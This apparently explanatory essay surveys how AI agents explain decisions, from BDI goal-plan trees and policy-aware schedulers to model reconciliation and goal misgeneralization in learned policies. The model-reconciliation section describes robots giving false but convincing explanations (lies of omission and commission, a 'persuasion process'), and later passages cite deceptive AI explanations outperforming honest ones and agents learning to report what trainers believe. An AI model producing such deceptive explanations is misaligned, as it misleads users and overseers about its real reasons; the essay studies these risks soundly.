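Unlike the delivery robot's scores, which determined its route, a language model's written comparison may not have influenced its choice. The log is also in chronological order and doesn't mark the important decisions, so someone has to find them. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that if several agents worked together, an explanation must also trace which agent did what and how their collaboration produced the result.

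*From Features to Actions* describes an agent's written reasoning as self-reported and recommends checking it against the tool calls and results. This would catch an agent that wrote "I'll take the canal path" and then sent the robot down High Street, but not one that took the canal path and gave a false reason for choosing it.

The same study examined how useful these logs are for diagnosing failures. Its researchers collected 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini and 33 runs of a web assistant based on GPT-4.1, both models from 2025. GPT-5 checked each log for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the task's state. It was not told whether the agent had succeeded.

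The airline agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs in which GPT-5 found that it had lost track, compared with 73.5% of the others. This was the clearest sign of failure in the airline runs, but only 16 runs had the fault. The paper also reports 28 successes and 22 failures, while its percentages imply 31 and 19. The web assistant succeeded only twice, which is too few to show much about what separates success from failure.

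To compare this with feature attribution, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no answers, one for each kind of fault. They trained a simple statistical model to predict success from these answers and applied SHAP, a standard attribution method, to it. SHAP ranked departures from the user's intent as the most influential fault, followed by losing track of the task and using tools incorrectly.

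SHAP could not have shown where a particular run went wrong, because the six answers did not record when anything happened. The researchers also applied it only to the statistical model's predictions, never to the agent's own choices. The study is therefore stronger evidence for reading logs to find faults than for the claim that attribution methods cannot explain agents. The researchers say their approach mainly supports conclusions about correlation. A log might show that the airline agent lost track of a passenger's booking, but if she asks why it cancelled her Tuesday flight instead of her Thursday one, she needs to know how the agent compared the two, and the log may not contain that.

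## Answering "why" from goals, beliefs and preferences

Some agents represent their decisions in a form that software can turn directly into an answer to "why". A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent explicitly stores its beliefs, its desires (goals) and its intentions (the plans it has adopted to reach those goals). According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), most BDI systems use plans that developers wrote in advance, so the agent chooses among known options under known conditions.

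In 2026, Winikoff published an algorithm that uses a BDI agent's goals and beliefs to answer questions such as "why did you do X instead of F?" The algorithm extends a method that Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues described in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022), and both papers use the example of an agent that wants coffee.

### The goal-plan tree

The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree, which lays out every way the agent has of reaching a goal. The goal at the top of the coffee tree is to get coffee, and the agent has three options:

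- It can get free but bad coffee from the kitchen if a staff card is available. It has to get a card, go to the kitchen and use the machine.
- It can get good, free coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is there. It has to go to the office, take a coffee pod and make the coffee.
- It can buy very good coffee from a shop if it has money. It has to go to the shop, pay and get the coffee.

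Some goals in the tree, such as getting kitchen coffee, require the agent to complete every step below them. Others require it to choose one option. To get a staff card, for example, the agent can use its own card or a colleague's.

The actions are at the bottom of the tree, and each can have preconditions and effects. For example, the agent can use the kitchen machine only if it is in the kitchen and has a card. Being in the kitchen is an effect of going there.

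### Extracting desires, beliefs and valuings

Winikoff's answers consist of desires, beliefs and valuings, three kinds of factor taken from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their behaviour. Valuings are likes or dislikes for an action or its outcome, and in this algorithm they are preferences for one option over another. To explain an action, the algorithm needs the tree, a list of the agent's actions, and a record of which conditions held at the time.

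To find the desires, the algorithm starts at the action and moves up the tree, collecting each goal it passes. It skips goals that were only a choice between options, because the option the agent took is more informative. A listener who hears "I wanted kitchen coffee" already knows that the agent wanted coffee.

To find the beliefs, it collects the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, except those that an earlier step was bound to satisfy. It adds the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it, since the agent could not have reached the action without them. At each choice on the way up, it adds the failed conditions of any options that were unavailable.

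The algorithm derives valuings from the same choices. If the agent did not take an available option, the algorithm reports that the agent preferred the option it took.

Suppose the agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was not in her office. A user asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm returns the six factors in this table. The last column shows which of them remain if the user asks why the agent did not get a colleague's card instead.

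| Factor | Where it comes from | Remains? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | A goal above the action | No |
| I had my own card | A precondition of the action | Yes |
| A staff card was available | The condition on the kitchen option | No |
| Ann was not in her office | The failed condition on the office option | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | An available option that the agent did not take | Yes |
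| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | An available option that the agent did not take | No |

The last factor may seem odd, since the shop has better coffee. The 2022 method can explain preferences like this because it labels each option with its quality, cost and distance. The agent could say that it chose worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer, even though quality mattered most. The method can also report failed attempts. If the agent had gone to Ann's office, found that she had left for a meeting and then gone to the shop, its answer would mention trying the office first.

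### What the foil removes

"Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" is a contrastive question. The foil is the action the agent did not take, getting a colleague's card. People often have a foil in mind even when they don't mention one. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer, removing whatever does not help explain why the agent took its action instead of the foil.

Here, the agent's actual path and the foil are the same until the choice of card. Whichever card it used, the agent would have wanted kitchen coffee and a staff card would have been available, so the algorithm removes both factors. Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop explain why the agent went for kitchen coffee, but the user has not questioned that choice. Only two factors explain the choice of card. The agent had its own card, and it preferred using that to using a colleague's.

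The algorithm also removes the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about a particular action implies that it was the first to surprise them. This follows from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

A foil does not always shorten the answer. Suppose the user asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" The two paths separate at the top of the tree, and under Winikoff's rules all six factors remain in the answer. It would include the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop.

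If the user does not name a foil, the algorithm finds all the valid ones and keeps every factor that is relevant to at least one of them. A valid foil is an action that the agent did not take but could have taken at a point where it had a choice. If the user asks why the agent got its own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. All six factors are relevant to going to the shop, so the user would get the full answer again.

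Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers usually are by generating 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes and comparing the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. Once the full answer had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same as the full answer grew. The trees had meaningless labels for goals and conditions, so the experiment could not test whether people would find the answers useful.

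### How people responded to the explanations

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about their trust in the system. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none.

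In one scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full explanations did. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17, a difference that narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.042).

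But when participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The foil was tossing the pancake, so the contrastive explanation was just "because I have a spatula". Winikoff suggests that participants may not have considered tossing it a likely alternative. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have wanted to know that the first side was ready, which only the full explanation mentioned.

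In the other such scenario, the drone had agreed to guide a rescue worker but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that the drone had not yet reached the station. This explains why it was flying rather than charging, but not why it had stopped guiding the rescue worker.

In the same two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce trust and confidence. Other researchers have found that explanations can make people less likely to follow a system's advice.

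The design of the study may also have contributed. Every participant read a description of the situation that said the drone's battery was low, so even the group without explanations knew the most important fact, which real users often would not. The systems also behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so the study cannot show whether an explanation would help people notice a bad decision.

Earlier surveys looked at which factors people want to hear. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of the coffee agent's behaviour. The top two both included valuings. One combined a general valuing with a belief, for example that this was the best coffee available and the agent had no money. The other compared the options, for example by saying the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining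 BDI Agent Behaviour* (2023), also found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations with valuings, and found evidence that single-factor explanations are too short. The contrastive explanations about the mixer and the spatula each had only one factor.

### Why these answers are faithful by construction

Ratings of trust and preference cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. The argument that Winikoff's answers are faithful is that the algorithm takes the reasons from the same tree that determined the agent's options, rather than guessing at them afterwards. If the agent says it did not get office coffee because Ann was out, the program had checked whether Ann was in and ruled out the office because she was not.

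This is a much better basis for an explanation than a separate component trained to sound convincing. But an answer can still include a belief that made no difference to the choice. The algorithm lists the failed condition of every unavailable option, whether or not the agent would have chosen that option had it been available. If the agent prefers kitchen coffee to office coffee, it would have gone to the kitchen even with Ann in her office. Engineers could check this with an intervention test, by changing the agent's belief about Ann and rerunning the choice.

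The argument also assumes that the tree describes how the agent actually chooses. This matters most for valuings, because the algorithm infers them from the choice. If the agent could have used a colleague's card but used its own, the algorithm outputs a preference for its own card. That is accurate if the agent compares its options by how much it values them, as in the value-based plan selection that Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues proposed in *No Pizza for You* (2017). But agents written in the programming language Jason go through their plans in order and take the first one whose condition holds. Such an agent might use its own card only because a programmer listed that plan first. "I preferred my own card" would then be a post hoc rationalisation, even though an algorithm produced it from the agent's own plans.

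Winikoff's trees have a separate type of choice for options the agent considers in a fixed order. For these choices, the algorithm reports only the failed conditions of earlier options, not a preference. The developer has to label each choice, and a wrong label can produce a false reason. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to Jason and reports a preference only if it has explicit information about preferences.

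They also add times to the explanations, because a tree shows what an agent can do but not what happened on a particular run. In their example, a cleaning robot searches one location after another. It finds no garbage at step 1, moves on, and picks up garbage at step 2. When a user asks why it picked up the garbage, the answer includes the beliefs that there was no garbage at step 1 and that there was garbage at step 2. Without the times, those beliefs would contradict each other.

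Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues say that missing information may make their explanations less detailed but never incorrect. This is true only if the record is accurate. For the cleaning robot, they converted the record by hand into the format their explanation program needed, but they expect to automate this step.

A timestamped log can also show when the foil stopped being possible. In *Ex-Plan* (2026), Davies and Esfandiari describe a household robot that ordered beer online. Its user asks why it did not get one from the fridge. Their method finds the plan the robot followed and one that would have led to the foil, then lists the conditions that only the second plan requires, in this case that there is beer in the fridge. Next, it searches backwards through the log for the last event that made this condition false. The robot believed beer was available until it reached the fridge and found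 none, so that discovery is the explanation.

If several plans could have led to the foil, the method picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan the robot followed. This is a guess about what the user had in mind, and if it is wrong, the method could accurately answer a question the user did not ask.

Finally, the translation into English must add nothing. The 2022 method includes a translation algorithm, and its output is clumsy but stays close to the factors. In Winikoff's user study, software generated the factors and a person put them into English. In two scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies to a rescue worker, but the full explanations described its task as guiding the worker. This appears to be a mistake, which could have come from a label in the tree or from the translation. A language model that rewrote the factors in more natural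 English would have even more opportunities to add or change a reason.

### Rerunning a decision to explain it

An agent can also explain a decision by making it again under different constraints. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) do this in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* for agents subject to policies, which are rules about what they may or must do. They write the agents in answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and constraints and a program called a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them. The agent can break a policy, but each violation adds a penalty, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty.

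One example is an agent that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies. The agent loses three points for going against a nurse's preference. For understaffing a shift, it loses five points plus one for each missing nurse, so it loses seven if it schedules one nurse on a shift that needs three.

In an example from Merhout and Inclezan, a nurse called Zelda wants her days off to start on a Saturday, and the agent gives her Saturday 3 February off. When a user asks why, the program forbids that day off and runs the scheduler again. The new schedule incurs a three-point penalty for breaking Zelda's preference, so the program gives her preference as the reason. This method changes the action and checks the resulting penalty, whereas Debrief, the fighter-pilot system, changed facts about the situation to see whether the action changed.

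This works well when the solver can finish its search. Another nurse, Howard, has no preferences, and a user asks why he isn't on the day shift on 8 February. To answer, the program requires the scheduler to put him on that shift, but there are too many combinations to check. If five seconds pass without a new schedule, the program stops the search and uses the latest one it found. In that schedule, a nurse called Yanni works a night shift although she prefers days, so the program gives her preference as the reason.

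The program adds a note that other schedules may violate different policies, and Merhout and Inclezan acknowledge that the choice of Yanni was arbitrary. But the explanation also includes the claim that "all possible schedules would violate policies" if Howard worked that day shift, which an unfinished search cannot establish. If some schedule could give him the shift without any penalty, the solver left him off it only because it happened to find another equally good schedule, not because of Yanni's preference.

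Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said each explanation made sense on first reading, and most of the others said they had to reread it. Five wanted more information about Howard's schedule, and three wanted more about Zelda's. People's judgements of clarity could not reveal the problem with the unfinished search.

Luckcuck and colleagues proposed a similar idea for their nuclear-inspection rover, a dry run that explains why an agent would not carry out an instruction. The explanation software passes the instruction to the BDI agent, which looks for a suitable plan and reasons about it as usual while the rover stays still. If a condition prevents the agent from using the plan, that condition is the answer. Developers would probably have to modify the agent so that the explanation software could start the agent's reasoning and identify the right plan.

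Luckcuck and colleagues also want engineers to do dry runs in a simulator before they connect the software to a robot. The engineers could ask about each safety rule and check that the agent refuses to break it for the right reason. Each dry run covers only one situation, but for some BDI agents, a program model checker can exhaustively check the agent's code. It could prove, for example, that the rover never chooses a waypoint it believes is too close to a drum of waste.

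Such a proof is about what the rover believes, and its beliefs can be wrong. In this design, the BDI agent makes the main decisions, but neural networks may handle narrower tasks such as recognising objects in camera images. If a network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover can truthfully report that it changed course because it believed an obstacle was there. If it also showed the operator the image, as Luckcuck and colleagues suggest, the operator might see that there was only a shadow, but would still not know why the network classified it as an obstacle.

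## Fitting the explanation to what the listener believes

Winikoff's algorithm builds its answers from the agent's goals and beliefs. Apart from the foil, it ignores what the listener believes, although people often ask "why" because the agent knows something they don't. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call an explanation given purely in the agent's terms a soliloquy. They propose model reconciliation, in which the agent finds where the listener's understanding of the task differs from its own and corrects the listener until the plan makes sense to them.

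### Correcting the listener's model

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from reception to a laboratory. The corridor route takes 6 minutes and the courtyard route takes 10. Crates have fallen across the corridor, so the robot sets off through the courtyard. The receptionist doesn't know about the crates and asks why it is going the long way round. The robot replies that crates are blocking the corridor, and she can now see that the courtyard is the best route.

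A model, in this sense, is a description of the task. It contains the starting situation, the goal, and the actions available, with the conditions, effects and cost of each. Call the robot's model R and the listener's model H. For a plan π and a model M, let cost(π, M) be what the plan costs in that model, which is infinite if the plan would fail, and let best(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) gives the formal condition in three parts:

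1. cost(π, R) = best(R). The plan is the best one in the robot's model.
2. H′ = H + E. The explanation E is a set of corrections that turns the listener's model H into a new model, H′.
3. cost(π, H′) = best(H′). The same plan is also the best one in the corrected model.

Before the robot answers, the courtyard costs 10 in the receptionist's model and the best plan costs 6. Once she knows about the crates, the corridor's cost becomes infinite and the best plan also costs 10, so the third condition holds.

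Corrections can also concern what the robot can do. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. The correction is that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in.

An explanation that meets the third condition is complete. The robot could always give a complete explanation by listing every difference between the two models, but most of them might be irrelevant to the question. A minimally complete explanation is a complete explanation with the fewest possible corrections. Suppose there is also a basement route that costs 8, and the receptionist doesn't know that it is flooded. If the robot mentions only the crates, she will wonder why it didn't use the basement, so the minimally complete explanation includes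 both the crates and the flood. If the lift is also broken but none of the routes uses it, the robot leaves that out.

The algorithm finds the smallest set by trying corrections to the listener's model and working out the best plan after each one, until the robot's plan is best. In tests on rover-planning problems, the robot's and listener's models differed in ten places, but one or two corrections were enough. In logistics problems with five differences, the explanations needed four or five corrections. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

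The method assumes that the robot knows what the listener believes and the listener can plan as well as the robot can. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user's question instead adds a constraint to the planning problem. If the receptionist asks why the robot didn't use the basement, the planner can look for a plan that uses it, much as Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler reruns its search.

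A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the listener expects, but this may require a worse plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, compared the options on simulated search-and-rescue maps. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and plans that already looked best on the human's map had a cost of 16.

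### When a false correction works just as well

The third condition does not involve the robot's model, so a false correction can satisfy it. Suppose the corridor and the basement both lead to the laboratory through the same fire door, which is open. The robot could tell the receptionist that the door is locked.

| Route | What she believes at first | After two true corrections | After one false correction |
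|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | Blocked by crates | Behind a locked door |
| Basement | 8 | Flooded | Behind a locked door |
| Courtyard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best route | Corridor | Courtyard | Courtyard |

The lie would convince the receptionist just as well and is shorter, but only the true corrections pass an intervention test. If someone cleared the crates, the robot would take the corridor, and if someone pumped out only the basement, it would take the basement. The lock has no effect on its choice because the robot knows the door is open.

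In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a similar case. A human supervisor asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool, then wonders why its route is so roundabout. To explain the route truthfully, the robot has to correct the supervisor on two points, because rubble blocks the way in two places. It could make just one correction if it falsely claimed that there is no door between the engine room and the pool. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of omission, because the robot denies something that is in its own model. Claiming that rubble blocks the door would be a lie of commission, because the robot's model contains no rubble there.

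Lies of commission are harder to compute, but that doesn't prevent them. With ten differences between the models, there are 1,024 possible sets of true corrections. If the planner can also make things up, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the combined size of both models rather than with the number of differences.

To rule out such lies, the planner must also require every correction to bring the listener's model into agreement with R. The 2017 algorithm includes this rule, and Chakraborti and colleagues warned that relaxing it would let the planner deceive people. The first condition, that the plan be the best one in the robot's own model, is also necessary. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a "persuasion process" without either condition, in which the robot could take a bad route and give the listener beliefs that make the route look good.

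A listener can't tell from the explanation whether the planner followed these rules. To check, someone has to save the model the planner used and compare the corrections with it. The comparison would not show whether the model itself was wrong.

The extra condition also doesn't prevent omissions. Later in the story about the pool, the supervisor notices that a wall beside it has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot has to admit that this path is blocked too. It hadn't said so earlier because the supervisor didn't know about the collapsed wall and so didn't need to be told. To avoid such surprises, Chakraborti and colleagues define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that stays complete no matter how many of the remaining differences the listener discovers. According to Chakraborti and Kambhampati, programmers would have to build in the other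 forms of deception deliberately, but omissions of this kind result from the search for short explanations.

### Would people accept a convenient lie?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, put these questions to 147 people recruited online. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One asks about the other's winding route. The true explanation would have to mention rubble in several places, so it would be quicker to claim falsely that a particular door is blocked. Both teammates were human for 49 participants. Another 50 judged a robot explaining itself to a human, and 48 imagined explaining themselves to a robot.

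Many participants in all three groups agreed that the lie was fine, and agreement was highest, at about 60%, among those who would be lying to a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, only that group still approved. The question was hypothetical and its wording was leading, since the statement that people rated included the claim that the lie "achieves the purpose of the explanation more effectively". The answers are therefore weak evidence of how a rescue worker would react to being misled by a robot.

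Participants also rated a high-level explanation, that the left and right blocks are not connected in the upper part of the map. This was accurate, but the teammate had not planned the route in these terms. Only 15% of the group with two human teammates objected, and more than half approved. Approval was about ten points higher when a robot gave the explanation. This suggests that many people will accept a true account even if they know that the agent composed it afterwards. That seems reasonable here, because the planner did take into account the rubble that disconnects the blocks. Participants might have approved just as much of a true statement that had no bearing on the route, but the survey did not include one.

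### What explanations do to listeners

In the 2018 experiment, 27 people played a game in which a robot showed them a route on a map that might be out of date. They could give up five points for a set of corrections, and they gained 50 points for judging correctly whether the route was the best one or merely workable. People who asked for explanations were usually right, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But whenever the corrections were complete, the right answer was that the route was the best one. Someone who just believed the robot would have scored well, and the experiment included no false corrections that might have misled them.

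Other researchers tested deceptive explanations in a preregistered experiment described by the MIT Media Lab. Nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true, then received feedback from either an accurate AI system or a deceptive one. The feedback either only labelled each headline true or false or also explained why. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that the deceptive system was more convincing than the accurate one when it gave explanations, and that it could strengthen belief in misinformation.

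*When AI Persuades* (2026) compared benign explanations with adversarial ones, which are designed to win people's trust in bad advice. Participants also said what they based their trust on. Among those who cited the explanation, trust was nearly identical for the two kinds. This comparison leaves out anyone who saw through an adversarial explanation and relied on their own knowledge instead. But participants cited the explanation more than any other basis, and about as often when it was adversarial as when it was benign, so they don't seem to have stopped relying on it in large numbers.

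People can also misjudge answers when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers from AI systems that look up documents before they respond. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but participants did not always trust it more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people rely too much on an AI system when it writes an explanation supporting its answer. They tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. To counter this, the paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low.

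Explanations do not always increase reliance. Winikoff found no significant gain in trust over giving no explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how often people followed an AI system's advice instead of asking how much they trusted it. The explanations described how the inputs would have to differ for the output to change. Some gave a single value, such as the income at which a bank would approve a loan, while others gave a range. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. When the researchers hid key information about each case, people in every group followed the AI in most cases, and the effect of the explanations disappeared. Those participants may have relied on the AI because they had little other information.

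Placebic explanations have the form of an explanation but contain no useful information. Researchers use them to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation. An app might say that it recommended a salad because its algorithm had selected the salad. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several such experiments. In one, on a system that recommended healthy choices, empty explanations changed trust as much as real ones did. In another, they made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. But in a third, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

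The review followed an experiment by the same researchers that used chess puzzles to compare empty explanations with actionable ones, which give people information they can use. People who received the actionable explanations did significantly better on tests. Trust ratings may not distinguish real explanations from empty ones, but testing what people can do with the explanations sometimes will.

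Some users may want reassurance more than information. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems for their work. One doctor struggled to name anything they would do if they knew which variables a drug-dosing system had used, and said, "I think I would trust the application more."

### Asking people to predict the next choice

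Trust and satisfaction therefore cannot measure faithfulness. The receptionist would be as satisfied to hear about the locked door as about the crates and the flood. A better test is to ask her what the robot will do next, as Langley and colleagues suggested in 2017.

Suppose someone clears away the crates overnight and tells her. If the robot gave her the true explanation, she will expect it to use the corridor, and it will. If it told her the fire door was locked, she will expect it to use the courtyard again, and she will be wrong. The researcher has to pick a situation like this one, where the true and false explanations imply different actions.

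Chakraborti and Kambhampati give an example of a correct prediction that rests on a false belief. A robot sent to photograph a pool climbs over the rubble to get there, as its supervisor expects. She thinks it is going there to take the photo, but its real goal is to relax by the water after a day of searching. She could test this by asking for a photo of a different room and seeing whether the robot still heads for the pool.

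A wrong prediction doesn't prove that the explanation was bad either, because people make mistakes when they plan. In the 2018 experiment, participants paid for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. The researchers took this partly as a sign of how hard it was for people to work out the best route. If the receptionist predicts the wrong route, she may have misunderstood a good explanation. Researchers therefore need to compare her predictions with those of people who received no explanation and people who received a false one.

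## Why a learned policy may hold no reasons to report

The robots in the earlier examples could explain their routes because their programs contained goals, options and costs. A neural network can learn a policy that chooses good actions without containing any of these.

### From an observation to an action

Suppose a robot in a maze reaches a junction where it can go left or right. Its camera image enters the network as a list of numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, we'll use an image with only two pixels, with brightness 0.9 and 0.4, and a network with two units in its first layer. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the results. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. More weights then combine the units' outputs into a score for each action. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the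 constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Unit B | −1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Score for left | 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Score for right | −0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 | 0 |
| Probability of left | 2.34 ÷ (2.34 + 1) | 0.7 |
| Probability of right | 1 ÷ (2.34 + 1) | 0.3 |

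An engineer asked why the robot went left could truthfully show this table, but it contains no reason for the turn. The delivery robot's score of 11 for the canal path stood for nine minutes and one road crossing, whereas the 0.85 for left does not stand for a distance, a journey time or a forecast of what will happen after the turn. The 0.3 for right does not show that the robot considered that option and rejected it, because softmax gives every action a probability.

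The weights come from reinforcement learning. The training software lets the agent act, gives it a numerical reward when it does what the designers want, and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. After training, the network can run without the reward, and it need not contain any description of what was rewarded.

### Four obstacles to a true account

A learned policy may have no goal to report. A network can steer a robot out of a maze because certain patterns of pixels raise the score for certain turns, even if nothing in the network represents the exit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal rather than following a fixed set of reactions. On a simple grid, the probability was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably headed for the wrong square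 and 0.07 for one that moved randomly until it hit a memorised path. The calculation uses only the agent's movements, so a high probability does not establish that the network stores a goal.

An agent that does pursue something may not pursue what its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys. An engineer who knew the reward might say that the agent picked up the last key to open a chest, but it already had enough keys for every chest.

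Many units contribute to each decision, and they may not correspond to the concepts people use when they give reasons. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that steers a mouse through mazes containing cheese. The researchers measured how cheese in one place changed the network's internal numbers. When they subtracted that change, the mouse ignored the cheese. But the same subtraction worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. They had apparently removed a response to cheese in one area, which is much narrower than a desire for cheese.

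Finally, an agent's behaviour can fit several incompatible reasons. Watching the agent for longer will not rule any of them out if its behaviour fits all of them in every situation it meets.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. In the original version, the agent starts at the far left of each level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

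Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels until it reliably reached the coin. The explanation "it wants the coin" fitted everything the agent did in training, and would have correctly predicted its behaviour on new levels of the same kind. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still competently avoiding obstacles.

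Counting the coins the agent collected could have hidden this, because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

At least two explanations remained. The agent might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time.

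| Possible reason | Training levels | Coin moved | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin | Fits | Does not fit | Already ruled out |
| It wants to reach the wall | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| It moves right | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. The training software uses these estimates to improve the policy. An explanation based on this critic would have been wrong, even though its estimates seem a promising place to look for reasons. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. These values suggest that the agent was going to the wall, but the policy took it straight through the wall.

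More varied training can remove some of this ambiguity. Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were. But designers have to think of the right feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

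In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find one type of coloured shape in a maze, or first one type and then another. They then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward.

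The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This suggests that the agents had stable preferences, although the scores are part of the researchers' model and the network may not contain them. Nobody could have inferred these preferences from the most recent reward alone.

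A developer might train a network to report its own reasons, but that training would be ambiguous too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent could learn to predict the correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give, and both policies would be optimal during training. Similarly, a CoinRun agent could learn to give the explanation its trainers believed, that it was going for the coin.

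### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers can also look for reasons inside the network. Some of the best evidence that a learned policy can contain them comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban through reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or an explicit model of the game. Each of the network's three layers has a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square on the board. The network updates these memories three times before each move.

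The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. One type of probe used the numbers for a square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own movements. Both were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions improved, which suggests that the network used the extra time to refine its plan.

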